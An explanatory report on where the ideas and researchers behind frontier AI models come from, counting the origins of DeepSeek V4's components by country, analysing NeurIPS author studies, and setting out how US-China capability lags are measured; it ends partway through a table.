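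The remaining parts are from post-training. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained systems on human judgements of which of two behaviours was better, and this became the standard way to make chatbots helpful. V4 uses a later version of this method, in which the model itself grades answers against written criteria, with only a few human labels.

GRPO, which Zhihong Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek published in February 2024, decides how strongly to reinforce each answer. OpenAI's earlier method, PPO, trains a second network to predict how good an answer ought to be and rewards the model for beating the prediction. GRPO drops the second network. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer's reward r is compared with its own group:

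advantage = (r − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

If one of four answers is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the correct answer a score of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the correct answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

DeepSeek used GRPO to train separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding, then merged them by on-policy distillation, in which one model writes answers and the specialist for that subject scores every token. Yuxian Gu and colleagues at Tsinghua University and Microsoft published a form of this distillation method in 2023.

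| Part of V4 | First paper | Where the authors worked | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Bahdanau and colleagues, 2014 | Montreal | Canadian university |
| Subword tokens | Sennrich and colleagues, 2015 | Edinburgh | British university |
| Residual connections | He and colleagues, 2015 | Beijing | Microsoft (US) |
| Mixture of experts | Shazeer and colleagues, 2017 | United States | Google (US) |
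| Transformer | Google researchers, 2017 | United States | Google (US) |
| Learning from human preferences | Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | San Francisco, London | OpenAI, Google (US) |
| AdamW | Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017 | Freiburg | German university |
| RMSNorm | Zhang and Sennrich, 2019 | Edinburgh, Zurich | British and Swiss universities |
| SwiGLU | Shazeer, 2020 | United States | Google (US) |
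| Rotary embeddings | Su and colleagues, 2021 | Shenzhen | Zhuiyi (China) |
| On-policy distillation | Gu and colleagues, 2023 | Beijing | Tsinghua (China), Microsoft (US) |
| Narrow and shared experts | Dai and colleagues, 2024 | China | DeepSeek (China) |
| GRPO | Shao and colleagues, 2024 | China | DeepSeek (China) |
| Multi-token prediction | Gloeckle and colleagues, 2024 | Paris | Meta (US) |
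| Hyper-connections | Zhu and colleagues, 2024 | China | ByteDance (China) |
| Muon | Jordan and colleagues, 2024 | mainly United States | independent (US) |
| Constrained hyper-connections | DeepSeek, 2026 | China | DeepSeek (China) |
| Compressed attention | DeepSeek, 2026 | China | DeepSeek (China) |

### The count by country and period

With credit split equally where a part has two homes, the eighteen parts divide as follows.

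| | Up to 2019 | Since 2020 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| By place of work: China | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| United States | 2.5 | 2 | 4.5 |
| Europe | 3.5 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Canada | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| By ownership: United States | 4 | 3.5 | 7.5 |
| China | 0 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Europe | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Canada | 1 | 0 | 1 |

China leads when the parts are counted by where the work was done, and the United States leads when they are counted by who owns the laboratory. The two counts differ because Microsoft did some of the work in Beijing, Meta in Paris and DeepMind in London. The change over time is larger than the difference between the two counts. Chinese laboratories account for one of the eight older parts and seven of the ten newer ones.

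Developers tend to use their own inventions, which explains part of that rise. DeepSeek made four of the eighteen parts. Without those four, China has 4 of the remaining 14 by place of work, and the United States and Europe have 4.5 each. By ownership, China has 2.5 of the 14 and the United States has 7.5. Even so, the list includes recent Chinese ideas from outside DeepSeek, such as ByteDance's hyper-connections.

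An independent catalogue gives the United States a much bigger share. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pre-training methods used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3, both from 2024. The United States is credited with 22 of them alone and shares credit for two more, while China has six and the United Kingdom three. Only one of the 28 methods from before 2024, rotary embeddings, is Chinese, but China has five of the eight from 2024, all from DeepSeek. Barnett warns that the Chinese share is probably too high because developers tend to cite their own organisation's work.

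Barnett's list has a larger American share partly because half of it comes from an American model and partly because it includes the engineering of large training runs. Of its nine methods for splitting a run across many chips, seven are American, one is Canadian, one is from Singapore and none is Chinese. This fits the idea that working with the largest clusters produces know-how. However, both models behind the list date from 2024, and DeepSeek has since published a good deal of such engineering, including methods it tested on Huawei's chips.

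Barnett's country labels also mix the definitions. The catalogue labels FP8-LM, a 2023 method for training with less precise numbers that take less computing, as American because Microsoft made it, but several of its authors worked at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing, as the inventors of residual networks did.

### Chinese ideas in American models

If Chinese methods matter outside China, they should appear in models made elsewhere. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes Nvidia's 550-billion-parameter open-weight model of June 2026. The model extends the design of a smaller one, described in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), and its foundations are mostly American. Most of its layers use Mamba-2, a 2024 method by Tri Dao and Albert Gu, who worked at American universities. Mamba-2 keeps a fixed-size summary instead of storing an entry for every token. A few attention layers, in a memory-saving form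 from Google, let distant parts of the text interact. The model has no position embeddings, rotary or otherwise.

Some of the parts around this core draw on Chinese work. Nvidia used a version of GRPO, generating sixteen answers to each question, and it credits multi-token prediction to both Meta and DeepSeek. It then merged more than ten specialist models by on-policy distillation, much as DeepSeek did with V4. Both companies cite the same October 2025 post by Thinking Machines Lab, an American start-up.

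Nvidia's mixture-of-experts design, LatentMoE, builds on DeepSeek's narrow experts. The network shrinks the vector it sends to each expert, from 8,192 numbers to 2,048 in Ultra. Loading an expert and sending it data then take a quarter as much bandwidth, so Nvidia includes four times as many experts. The company introduced the design in *LatentMoE* (January 2026).

By July the idea was back in China. Moonshot's Kimi K3 uses essentially the same LatentMoE, according to *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, a series of short analyses by the machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka. Raschka also notes that LatentMoE resembles DeepSeek's MLA, since both save work by compressing large vectors. Resemblance is weaker evidence of influence than a citation, and Nvidia's engineers explain their design by the need to limit data movement between chips. Kimi (2026), Moonshot's announcement, emphasizes two parts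 that the company developed itself, a new form of attention and a new way of linking distant layers.

An American start-up's model also draws on both American and Chinese research. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a 400-billion-parameter model trained with Muon, the American optimiser that Moonshot had shown how to scale. Arcee adjusts a bias for each expert to keep a few experts from getting all the tokens, an approach that DeepSeek published in August 2024.

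Nvidia also trained on data generated by Chinese models. DeepSeek's models wrote 3.7 million answers to mathematics problems for post-training, often several to the same problem, and Alibaba's Qwen wrote 5.4 million summaries of court cases for pre-training. An open-weight OpenAI model wrote the 3.5 million worked examples in competitive programming. A list of parts omits this data, so it understates how much Chinese developers and OpenAI contributed to Nvidia's model.

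### How far to trust a list of parts

A list like this depends on who draws it up. *DeepSeek-V4* also credits a way of assigning tokens to experts from Facebook, an attention shortcut from Google, the attention sink from researchers at MIT and elsewhere, and a memory-saving method from Microsoft's American staff. If these had their own rows, the United States would lead by place of work as well, with 8.5 parts to China's 8. Adding DeepSeek's methods for sparse attention, balancing experts and stabilizing training would put China back in front with 11. The exact ranking therefore can't support any conclusion, but the Chinese share has grown since 2020 under all these versions of the list.

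Reference lists have the opposite problem, because they leave out work that everyone takes for granted. *DeepSeek-V4* calls residual connections "conventional" and cites neither He's paper on them nor Bahdanau's paper on attention. Tracing only what developers cite would omit two of the most important parts of the model and Montreal's entire contribution.

Counting parts equally is also misleading, because some matter far more than others. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates how much compute individual methods save. It finds that most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 could come from the move from LSTM networks to Transformers and the better balance of network size and data that DeepMind found with Chinchilla. The estimate extrapolates from experiments, but these two changes still accounted for most of the progress when a key assumption was varied by 25% either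 way. Google made both advances, the first in the United States and the second mostly in London. By this measure, China contributed little to progress before 2024. No comparable estimate covers the years since, when most of the Chinese parts appeared. Some of those parts may contribute very little, since DeepSeek's engineers say they kept many tricks to reduce risk, which made V4 "relatively complex".

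Many ideas also had several inventors:

- Rupesh Srivastava and colleagues in Switzerland published highway networks, which also carry a layer's input past the layer, about seven months before residual networks. They used learned gates where He's team used plain addition.
- Seventeen days after GRPO appeared, researchers at the Canadian company Cohere published a method that also judges each answer against others to the same question. Both resemble a 2019 proposal from Amsterdam.
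- Gu's paper on on-policy distillation and a similar one from Google DeepMind came out in the same month.
- *DeepSeek-V4* cites a 2020 paper, largely from Microsoft's Beijing laboratory, as a forerunner of multi-token prediction. Crediting that paper would move the idea from Paris to Beijing.

Near-simultaneous discoveries like these suggest that if one team had missed the idea, another would soon have found it. Coming second by a few weeks is nearly as good evidence as coming first that a country can invent frontier methods.

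The list omits the components that closed models use. When OpenAI released an open-weight model in 2025, its description included a simple way to cap extreme values inside the network. DeepSeek adopted the method for V4 and found that it made training much steadier. Companies such as OpenAI presumably have many more such methods, and while they stay secret, whoever publishes first gets the credit. This also happened with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI showed in 2024 that they worked but explained little about how, and DeepSeek published a detailed recipe a few months later. Like the counts of papers, the list therefore probably understates the American share, by an amount that nobody outside these companies can estimate.

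Finally, a list of advances describes only one point in time. Rotary embeddings, China's most widely adopted early contribution, are already becoming less common. Kimi K3 and Nvidia's Nemotron models do not use them, and according to Raschka's *inkling architecture benchmark notes*, Thinking Machines Lab replaced them in its 975-billion-parameter Inkling. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026, replaced its MLA layers with the sparse attention that DeepSeek developed after MLA.

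### What Canada and Europe got from being early

Canada and Europe are the best test of whether inventing important methods leads to a strong position later. Together they account for 4.5 of the eight older parts in V4, more than the United States and China combined. Their earlier record is stronger. In 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber, working in Munich and Lugano, published the LSTM, the leading language network before the Transformer. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto built AlexNet, which won an image-recognition contest by a large margin and, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), alerted researchers worldwide to the promise of deep learning.

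Yet Canada, France and the United Kingdom each have one model in Stanford HAI's list of 95 notable models from 2025. Google bought the Toronto group's start-up in 2013 and DeepMind in 2014. *From Turing to Tomorrow* recounts an earlier British case, in which the country built the first programmable electronic computers during the Second World War and much of the research then shifted to the United States.

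AlexNet's success is one explanation for why university groups in Toronto and Montreal could not compete with Google. *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences* (2025) attributes the revival of deep learning less to new algorithms than to running old ones on far larger datasets, and AlexNet drew attention to the graphics chips that made this possible. Once the method was public, the advantage went to whoever could pay for the most chips and data.

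The comparison slightly understates Britain's contribution, because it counts Google's models as American even though many people at DeepMind still work on them in London. Measured by place of work, Britain kept more of its early strength than the single model suggests, but it lost control over what happens to the results.

The Canadian experience is a poor guide to China in one respect. The parts of V4 that came from Canada and continental Europe before 2020 were developed at universities that had no large models to use them in. Most of the recent Chinese parts came from DeepSeek and ByteDance, which train large models and can use a new method in their next one. They still need chips to train it, and while Google could supply chips to the Toronto group, no one can easily supply them to a company in Hangzhou.

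## Where leading AI researchers study and work

Research papers list where each author works but rarely the university where they first studied, so tracing where researchers trained takes separate work. The best evidence comes from studies of people who published at NeurIPS in 2019, 2022 and 2025. MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's think tank until it closed in 2025, carried out the studies for 2019 and 2022. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang repeated them with newer data in the Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026.

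### How the studies trace people

MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* describes a random sample of 186 papers accepted at the 2022 conference. Researchers looked up all 867 authors on LinkedIn, personal websites and other public sources. They recorded where each author earned a first degree, attended graduate school and now worked, and where the employer had its headquarters. The 2019 study covered 175 papers and 675 authors.

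These studies use the country of a person's first degree as a rough proxy for country of origin. The AI scientist Fei-Fei Li, for example, grew up in Sichuan but would count as American in origin because she took her first degree at Princeton. MacroPolo also included graduate students, so it counted a doctoral student in Beijing as working in China, and it treated Hong Kong as part of China.

MacroPolo sampled 867 people for 2022 but put the margin of error at 7 percentage points, about what 186 independent observations would give. Co-authors often work in the same building, so each extra author on a paper adds little information.

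The 2025 study is much larger. NeurIPS accepted 5,823 papers that year, with 25,677 authors, and Ma and Yang traced 10,280 of those authors, or 40%. Stan (2026) reports in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* that the data came from OpenReview, the website that handles NeurIPS submissions, where researchers enter their own career histories. AI coding tools processed the records and people checked the results.

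With so many authors, chance would shift the shares by less than one percentage point. The greater risk is that the 60% of authors missing from the data, whose profiles have gaps, differ from the rest. Among the traced authors, the share working in China is 6.4 points higher than the share working in the United States. The two countries would be level overall if the United States led by a little over four points among the untraced authors.

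The 2019 shares for workplaces and first degrees in the table below come from Sheehan and Zhuang's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025). The 2019 figure for people staying in China comes from MacroPolo's *America's Got AI Talent* (2020), and the 2022 and 2025 shares come from the Carnegie Endowment.

| | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 1,428 | 2,671 | 5,823 |
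| Authors traced | 675 | 867 | 10,280 |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 46% | 34% |
| Working in China | 11% | 27% | 41% |
| First degree in China | 29% | 46% | 57% |
| Share of those with a Chinese first degree who work in China | 34% | 57% | 69% |

### A new leader, but about the same concentration

Between 2022 and 2025, China overtook the United States as the country where the most elite AI researchers work. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* gives unrounded shares, which can be squared and summed to give a concentration index. In 2022 the United States and China contributed 0.464² + 0.271², or 0.289. In 2025 they contributed 0.342² + 0.406², or 0.282. The remaining quarter of researchers work in many countries and add perhaps 0.02, so in both years the concentration was about the same as if three or four countries had equal shares. Elite researchers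 are therefore more concentrated than AI papers, but less concentrated than notable models or supercomputers.

In 2019 the United States and China together contributed about 0.36 to the concentration index, nearly all of it from the United States. As China caught up, researchers became more evenly spread across countries until about 2022. Since then, China's growing share has raised the index about as much as the falling American share has lowered it.

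Authors' first degrees have become far more concentrated by country. In 2019, 29% of authors had earned theirs in China and 20% in the United States, and these shares together contributed 0.12 to the index. By 2025 the shares were 57% and 13%, which contributed 0.34. This is partly because China's higher education system is so large. China awarded about 1.7 million bachelor's degrees in science and engineering in 2020, compared with 500,000 in the United States, according to 凤凰网.

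*The Economist* did its own analysis of NeurIPS authors and found a similar trend. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports that half of the 2025 researchers had begun their careers in China, up from 29% in 2019, and that nearly 70% of those with Chinese first degrees had stayed. 凤凰网 gives the 2025 share as 51% and adds that nine of the ten universities that produced the most authors were Chinese. Tsinghua alone accounted for 4% of authors, while MIT, the leading American university, accounted for 1%. The gap between 51% and Ma and Yang's 57% shows how much the choice of authors and definitions can matter, but both figures are far above the American share.

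The share of the world's elite authors who work in China rose from about 26% in 2022 to about 39% in 2025, because more of them now start in China and more of those who start there stay. The two changes contributed about equally. In 2022, 46% of elite authors had Chinese first degrees, and 57% of that group worked in China. If the same proportion had stayed in 2025, the larger group of Chinese graduates would have raised the share working in China to about 32%. The rest of the increase came from the proportion who stayed rising to 69%.

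That 39% is nearly all of the 41% who work in China, so only a few percent of China's elite AI researchers took their first degrees abroad. The United States depends much more on foreign universities. It keeps 89% of its own graduates, but because they make up only 13% of all authors, they fill about a third of the American positions. The Carnegie Endowment found that Chinese graduates' share of researchers in the United States rose by four percentage points between 2022 and 2025, even as more of them stayed in China.

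The number of elite researchers in the United States may have grown even though the country's share fell. NeurIPS accepted 2.2 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2022. If the number of authors grew at the same rate, about 1.6 times as many worked in the United States in 2025 as in 2022, and about 3.3 times as many worked in China.

South Korea kept 77% of its graduates, and its technical university KAIST climbed twelve places to third in the Carnegie Endowment's ranking of institutions. Both of Singapore's leading universities entered the top twenty. Europe kept only 60% of its graduates, and ETH Zurich and Oxford dropped out of the ranking, though a slightly larger share of the world's elite authors worked there than in 2022. India's share of authors fell by two points. Most of these shifts are minor, and the 2022 sample is too small to measure a two-point change like India's.

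### Three figures that are easy to misread

Carnegie publications give two different figures for the American share in 2022. Ma and Yang compare their 2025 results with 46% for the United States and 27% for China, while Sheehan and Zhuang give 42% and 28%. Both pairs are based on MacroPolo's work on the 2022 conference. They may differ in how they count people who work abroad for a foreign employer. For example, counting Microsoft's researchers in Beijing under the United States would raise the American share and lower the Chinese one, as in Ma and Yang's figures. This is a guess, and other changes in definition could have the same effect.

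With the lower pair, the American lead in 2022 shrinks from 19 points to 14. The two countries' contribution to the concentration index also falls to 0.255, so concentration would have risen slightly by 2025 instead of staying level. Neither change is large compared with a margin of error of 7 points. China moves into first place with either baseline, but the size of the American decline depends on the baseline, so any quoted figure should name it.

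The Carnegie Endowment also reports that 30 people with Chinese first degrees work in the United States for every person with an American first degree who works in China, down from 46 in 2022. Several news reports misread this ratio as a count of people going home. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) said that for every 30 Chinese researchers working in the United States, only one "made the reverse move from the United States to China". The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) described the one as having made "the opposite journey". Carnegie makes the mistake easy by calling the ratio a balance of "talent flows".

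The ratio does not count a researcher who graduated from Tsinghua, earned a doctorate in Pittsburgh and returned to work in China, because both the first degree and the workplace are Chinese. Returnees like this do not change the 1 in the ratio, however many there are.

The ratio also depends on a very small number of American graduates working in China. About 31% of the 2025 authors with Chinese first degrees, or some 1,830 people, worked outside China. Even if all of them were in the United States, a ratio of 30 to 1 would mean only about sixty American graduates in China. The same calculation for the 2022 sample of 867 authors gives three or four at most. One more could have changed the 2022 ratio substantially, so the drop from 46 to 30 is weak evidence of a trend.

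The reported net flows, a gain of 2,145 researchers for the United States and a loss of 1,729 for China, reflect decades of movement rather than one year's migration. Ma and Yang describe them as gains and losses "in 2025", but they match the number of traced authors working in each country minus the number who took their first degree there. About 4,170 worked in China and about 5,860 had first degrees from there, a difference of 1,690, and rounding accounts for the gap between that and 1,729. Someone who took a first degree in Shanghai and moved to California in 1995 therefore counts towards the 2025 loss. A country could show a large net loss even if more people were coming home each year than leaving.

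### Staying in the United States, and never leaving China

To find out whether researchers return to China, Sheehan and Zhuang went back to the 675 authors covered by the 2019 study. Of these, 100 had Chinese first degrees and worked or studied at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries. American institutions lost about 2% of the group a year. Of the 87 who stayed, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were still doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers.

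The stay rate hardly differs from the earlier norm, even though this was a period of visa delays, pandemic travel bans and criminal cases against Chinese scientists, many of which collapsed. MacroPolo found that 88% of Chinese graduates in its 2019 sample who completed graduate school in the United States stayed there.

Both findings can be true because moving to the United States and staying there are separate decisions. Most researchers who moved there stay, but fewer young researchers are moving. In 2019, 56% of authors with Chinese first degrees were at American institutions. In 2025, 69% were in China, so at most 31% could have been at American institutions. Sheehan and Zhuang had warned of this earlier, with less evidence.

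The 87% may also overstate how many will stay permanently. *China AI Atlas*, an online database of researchers with Chinese affiliations who publish at leading machine learning conferences, groups people by the year of their doctorate and shows that return is often delayed. Older groups who studied abroad have returned in meaningful numbers, while younger ones are still in temporary research posts, companies or their first laboratory. The groups grew from 164 people for 2015 to 1,480 for 2025, so any snapshot consists largely of people who have not yet had to choose whether to return.

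Evidence on inflows to the United States looks worse, though it measures something different. Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States fell by 89% between 2017 and 2025, and by 80% in the last year alone. These percentages appear to describe net flow (arrivals minus departures), which is how Stanford HAI measures mobility, so the decline could reflect more departures as well as fewer arrivals. The rolling twelve-month average of the American net flow fell from a peak of 325 in 2022 to 26 in 2025.

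The data come from Zeki, a company that identifies talent outside China, so they probably miss much of the movement between China and the United States. A collapse in this measure mainly concerns countries such as India and Canada, both of which had net outflows in 2025. It suggests that the United States has become less attractive to others as well as to Chinese students, but it can't confirm or contradict the NeurIPS studies.

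Ma attributes the change in China to both push and pull factors. In The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026), Ma describes the Chinese industry built by companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot as "formidable". Visa restrictions, especially for Chinese graduate students in science, also contribute to the change. The studies do not separate the two effects, which would be hard to do because both grew stronger over the same years. Sheehan told KrASIA, a technology news site, that five or ten years earlier anyone who wanted to do the best AI research had to come to the United States, but that this was no longer true in 2025. At NeurIPS that year, Ant Group, Taobao and the video company Kuaishou had booths to recruit people who might return to China.

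### The people behind DeepSeek

NeurIPS authors are a sample of researchers in general, while *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) covers the people who built one company's models. It traces the past affiliations of the 223 people named on DeepSeek's first five papers, using OpenAlex, the database of scholarly works that Hung used to count AI papers. Zegart and Johnston found affiliations for 201 of them. Of these, 111 had been only at Chinese institutions, and 49 had at some point been at an American one, most of them for a single year.

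A June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution covers seven papers, including the one on V4, with 356 authors in total. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole recorded careers in China, down from 55.2% a year earlier. Among the authors who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China.

If none of the missing 85 people had careers only in China, the share would be 41% of all 356, and if all of them did, it would be 65%. The upper end is more plausible, since someone with no publication record before DeepSeek is probably a recent graduate of a Chinese university or a member of staff who is not a researcher. DeepSeek's author lists include such staff. Of the 197 people listed for V3, 30 worked on labelling data and 17 on business and compliance.

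Some of the affiliations also look wrong. In Zegart and Johnston's 2025 data, some DeepSeek authors are listed at Boston Children's Hospital, the drug company Otsuka and the insurer Health First, and four authors appear never to have studied or worked in China. Some may have left DeepSeek or collaborated from abroad. But OpenAlex assigns papers to people automatically, and software can easily merge researchers whose Chinese names look identical in Latin letters. Such errors add false foreign affiliations, so the true share with careers only in China is probably higher than 53.5%.

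Profiles that combine two people would also inflate another result. The Hoover Institution found that the 80 authors with any American affiliation were the most cited group, averaging 4,108 citations each, and concluded that they were carrying home methods and credentials from American institutions. A combined profile has more affiliations and more citations, so some of the group's lead could come from errors in the database. Another part comes from DeepSeek's own papers, which attracted many citations after 2025.

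Even with these errors, DeepSeek's record shows that a team made up mostly of people who never studied or worked abroad can develop methods that laboratories elsewhere adopt. Zegart and Johnston identify Zhihong Shao, lead author of the GRPO paper, as one of four core contributors to both DeepSeek's 2024 coding model and its reasoning model, R1.

DeepSeek's core group has more experience abroad than its staff as a whole. Of the thirty-one people who appear on all seven papers, only ten, about a third, have careers entirely in China, compared with more than half of the whole pool. If foreign experience matters at DeepSeek, it seems to matter most among the people who have been there longest, though the numbers are small and the database errors could affect this group too.

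### What a conference author stands for

NeurIPS accepted four times as many papers in 2025 as in 2019, so a paper there is a less exclusive distinction than it was. MacroPolo called the conference's 2022 authors the top 20% of AI researchers, but it based that figure on the acceptance rate. The 20% is therefore a share of the people who submitted papers, not of everyone in the field.

MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) also traced a smaller group, the 955 authors whose papers NeurIPS chose for talks in 2022, as a stand-in for the top 2%. In this group, the United States was still by far the most common place to work. MacroPolo (2019) had found a similar gap at the 2018 conference, where Chinese-born researchers contributed about 9% of the most elite work but about a quarter of the wider upper tier. The 2025 headline shares cover all authors, so they do not show whether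 China also leads at the very top.

Secrecy distorts the comparison more. Google led the 2022 ranking, while Peking University, Tsinghua and KAIST took the top three places in 2025. The universities may have improved, but the ranking could also have changed this way if companies had stopped letting their staff publish. The 2025 data include a second-year doctoral student with one accepted paper but omit an engineer who has spent three years on unpublished training methods at OpenAI or Anthropic.

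China's lead of 6.4 points corresponds to about 1,640 of the 25,677 authors. The two countries would be level if American companies employed that many more researchers of NeurIPS standard who had stopped publishing than Chinese companies did. OpenAI listed 265 authors on the technical document for o1, its first reasoning model, so 1,640 is roughly six teams of that size. The leading American companies may well employ enough people to close the gap, but nobody outside them knows how many of their staff would have papers at the conference if they still published.

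Conference data are also a poor guide to who works at these companies, because the share of researchers who come from China or studied there evidently varies a great deal from one company to another. In the 2019 NeurIPS sample, 27% of researchers at American institutions had Chinese first degrees, and the share rose by another four points between 2022 and 2025. *The Economist* found that 15% of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese university, according to 凤凰网. At Meta, a leaked list suggested that half of the original superintelligence team came from China.

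Total headcounts are even less reliable. Digital Science counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States. Stanford HAI counts about 220,000 AI authors and inventors in the United States, nearly sixteen times Digital Science's US figure, and says the country has more AI talent than any other. That claim rests on the Zeki data, which leave out people in China, so it can't show that the United States is ahead of China.

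A few people may matter more than any of these totals. Citations are spread unevenly across OpenAI's o1 team. The average author had 4,403 and the median author 338, so the less-cited half of the team held under 4% of the total. Zegart and Johnston contrast this with DeepSeek, where the average was just over 1,000 and the median 249, and take DeepSeek's more even spread as a sign of depth. The OpenAI figures could equally reflect the strength of a team with several exceptional people. Citations are a weak measure of both depth and individual talent, because engineers who keep a training run stable may have almost none.

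The 87% US retention rate in Sheehan and Zhuang's study is another average that counts every researcher equally. Of the ten people who went back to China, two founded companies, two took senior posts at large technology companies, and five became professors at leading universities. One of the founders is Yang Zhilin, who graduated from Tsinghua in 2015, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and was lead author of several widely cited papers there. He returned and founded Moonshot AI in 2023, the company that later showed how to use the Muon optimiser in large models and released Kimi K3. More recently, Yao Shunyu, a prominent researcher at OpenAI, left for Tencent, KrASIA reported.

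Yang's own effect is harder to judge. Without Moonshot, some of its engineers would probably have gone to DeepSeek, Alibaba or ByteDance, and DeepSeek's record suggests that China would still have had a strong developer of open-weight models. But returning researchers may also improve the work of those around them, and the best evidence for this comes from other sciences. The Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* (2026) summarises a working paper by Shihang Ru and three colleagues, who tracked scientists publishing in elite chemistry, physics and life science journals from 2003 to 2022. The number returning to China each year rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022.

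Ru and colleagues studied scientists in China who already had co-authors abroad before they first worked with a returnee, to separate the effect of the returnee from that of foreign contacts in general. The quality of these scientists' work, measured by citations, rose by about 8% in the year of the joint paper and by about 15% three years later. Even scientists who never worked with a returnee did about 17% better at institutions that had gained one, although this could partly reflect returnees choosing institutions that were already improving.

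Chemists who returned outperformed similar colleagues who stayed in the United States, while life scientists who returned fell behind theirs. AI researchers might follow either pattern. A researcher who leaves an American company for Hangzhou brings more unpublished know-how than a widely published chemist does, but may have fewer chips to use it on.

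## How fast advances reach other countries, and by which routes

An advance can reach another country as an idea, when developers there start using the method, or as a capability, when a model made there gets the same scores. Nvidia's LatentMoE design, for example, took about six months to reach a leading Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3. Capabilities can take much longer. OpenAI described GPT-3, then the largest language model, in a free paper in May 2020, but two years later only a handful of organisations had built anything comparable. A company can also match a rival's scores without knowing its methods, by finding other methods or training on the rival's outputs.

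### How to measure a lag

Researchers measure how far China trails the United States in capability by plotting the scores of the best American and best Chinese models available on each date. The vertical distance between the two curves is the gap in points. The horizontal distance from the Chinese curve back to the American one is the lag, which is the time since the best American model was last at that level.

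Epoch AI draws these curves with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from dozens of benchmarks (standard tests) into one scale on which OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI treats scores within one point of each other as equal, measures the lag for every day, and averages the daily lags.

In the scores Epoch AI published with an estimate from May 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. American models had reached 157.7 by then, 6.1 points higher. The American record was about 150 until 18 November 2025, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5, so K2.6 had reached the American level of five months earlier.

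That answer depends on which American model one counts from, because K2.6 scored between two of them. The lag is more than eight months counting from GPT-5, which came out in August 2025 and which K2.6 had passed. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to fit a smooth line to each country's scores. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a gap of 6.1 points equals a little over five months.

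The choice of benchmark can matter more than the choice of line. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government office that tests AI models, published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) in July. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, scored 91% on GPQA, a public set of graduate-level science questions, the same as Anthropic's Opus 4.8. On PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%. The best models now answer nearly all the GPQA questions correctly, which leaves little room for differences, and public questions can end up in training data. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but CAISI's own software test put it well below the older Opus 4.6.

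The lag also depends on whether it is counted from a model's announcement or its release. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025, a difference of four months. Some models never reach the public, or reach only selected customers, as Anthropic's Mythos Preview did. In CAISI's test of writing software exploits, Mythos Preview scored 57% and Opus 4.8 scored 38%. A lag based on public releases leaves out that part of the American lead.

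Epoch AI also revises its scores. In its December 2025 data, DeepSeek-V3.2 trailed o3 by 2.2 points, and no Chinese model had yet passed o3. In its May 2026 data, the same two models were 0.8 points apart, which would count as a tie under the one-point rule.

Even an accurate estimate of how far Chinese models lag behind American ones does not show how long China would need to catch up if American companies stopped. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate the capabilities that Chinese companies get from their own compute, staff and data from those they get from the United States, for example by training on American models' outputs. If American progress stopped, Chinese companies could still approach the American level by copying, but they would have to develop any further advances themselves.

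### The estimates of 2025 and 2026

Between 2023 and December 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average, according to Epoch AI. The longest lag was 14 months, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to the first Chinese model to pass it, in May 2024. The shortest was four months.

Epoch AI's newer estimate compares open-weight models with closed ones. This is a fair substitute for comparing Chinese models with American ones, since most of the strongest open models are Chinese and the leading American companies keep their best models closed. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, put the average lag since January 2026 at four months, up from three in October 2025.

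Government testers have found lags of about the same size or longer. Digital Watch reported in *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* that CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind the US frontier. CAISI's British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tests how well models find and exploit software weaknesses. In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) reported the institute's first public estimate of how far open models trail closed ones in these skills.

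| Date | Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2025 | Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average |
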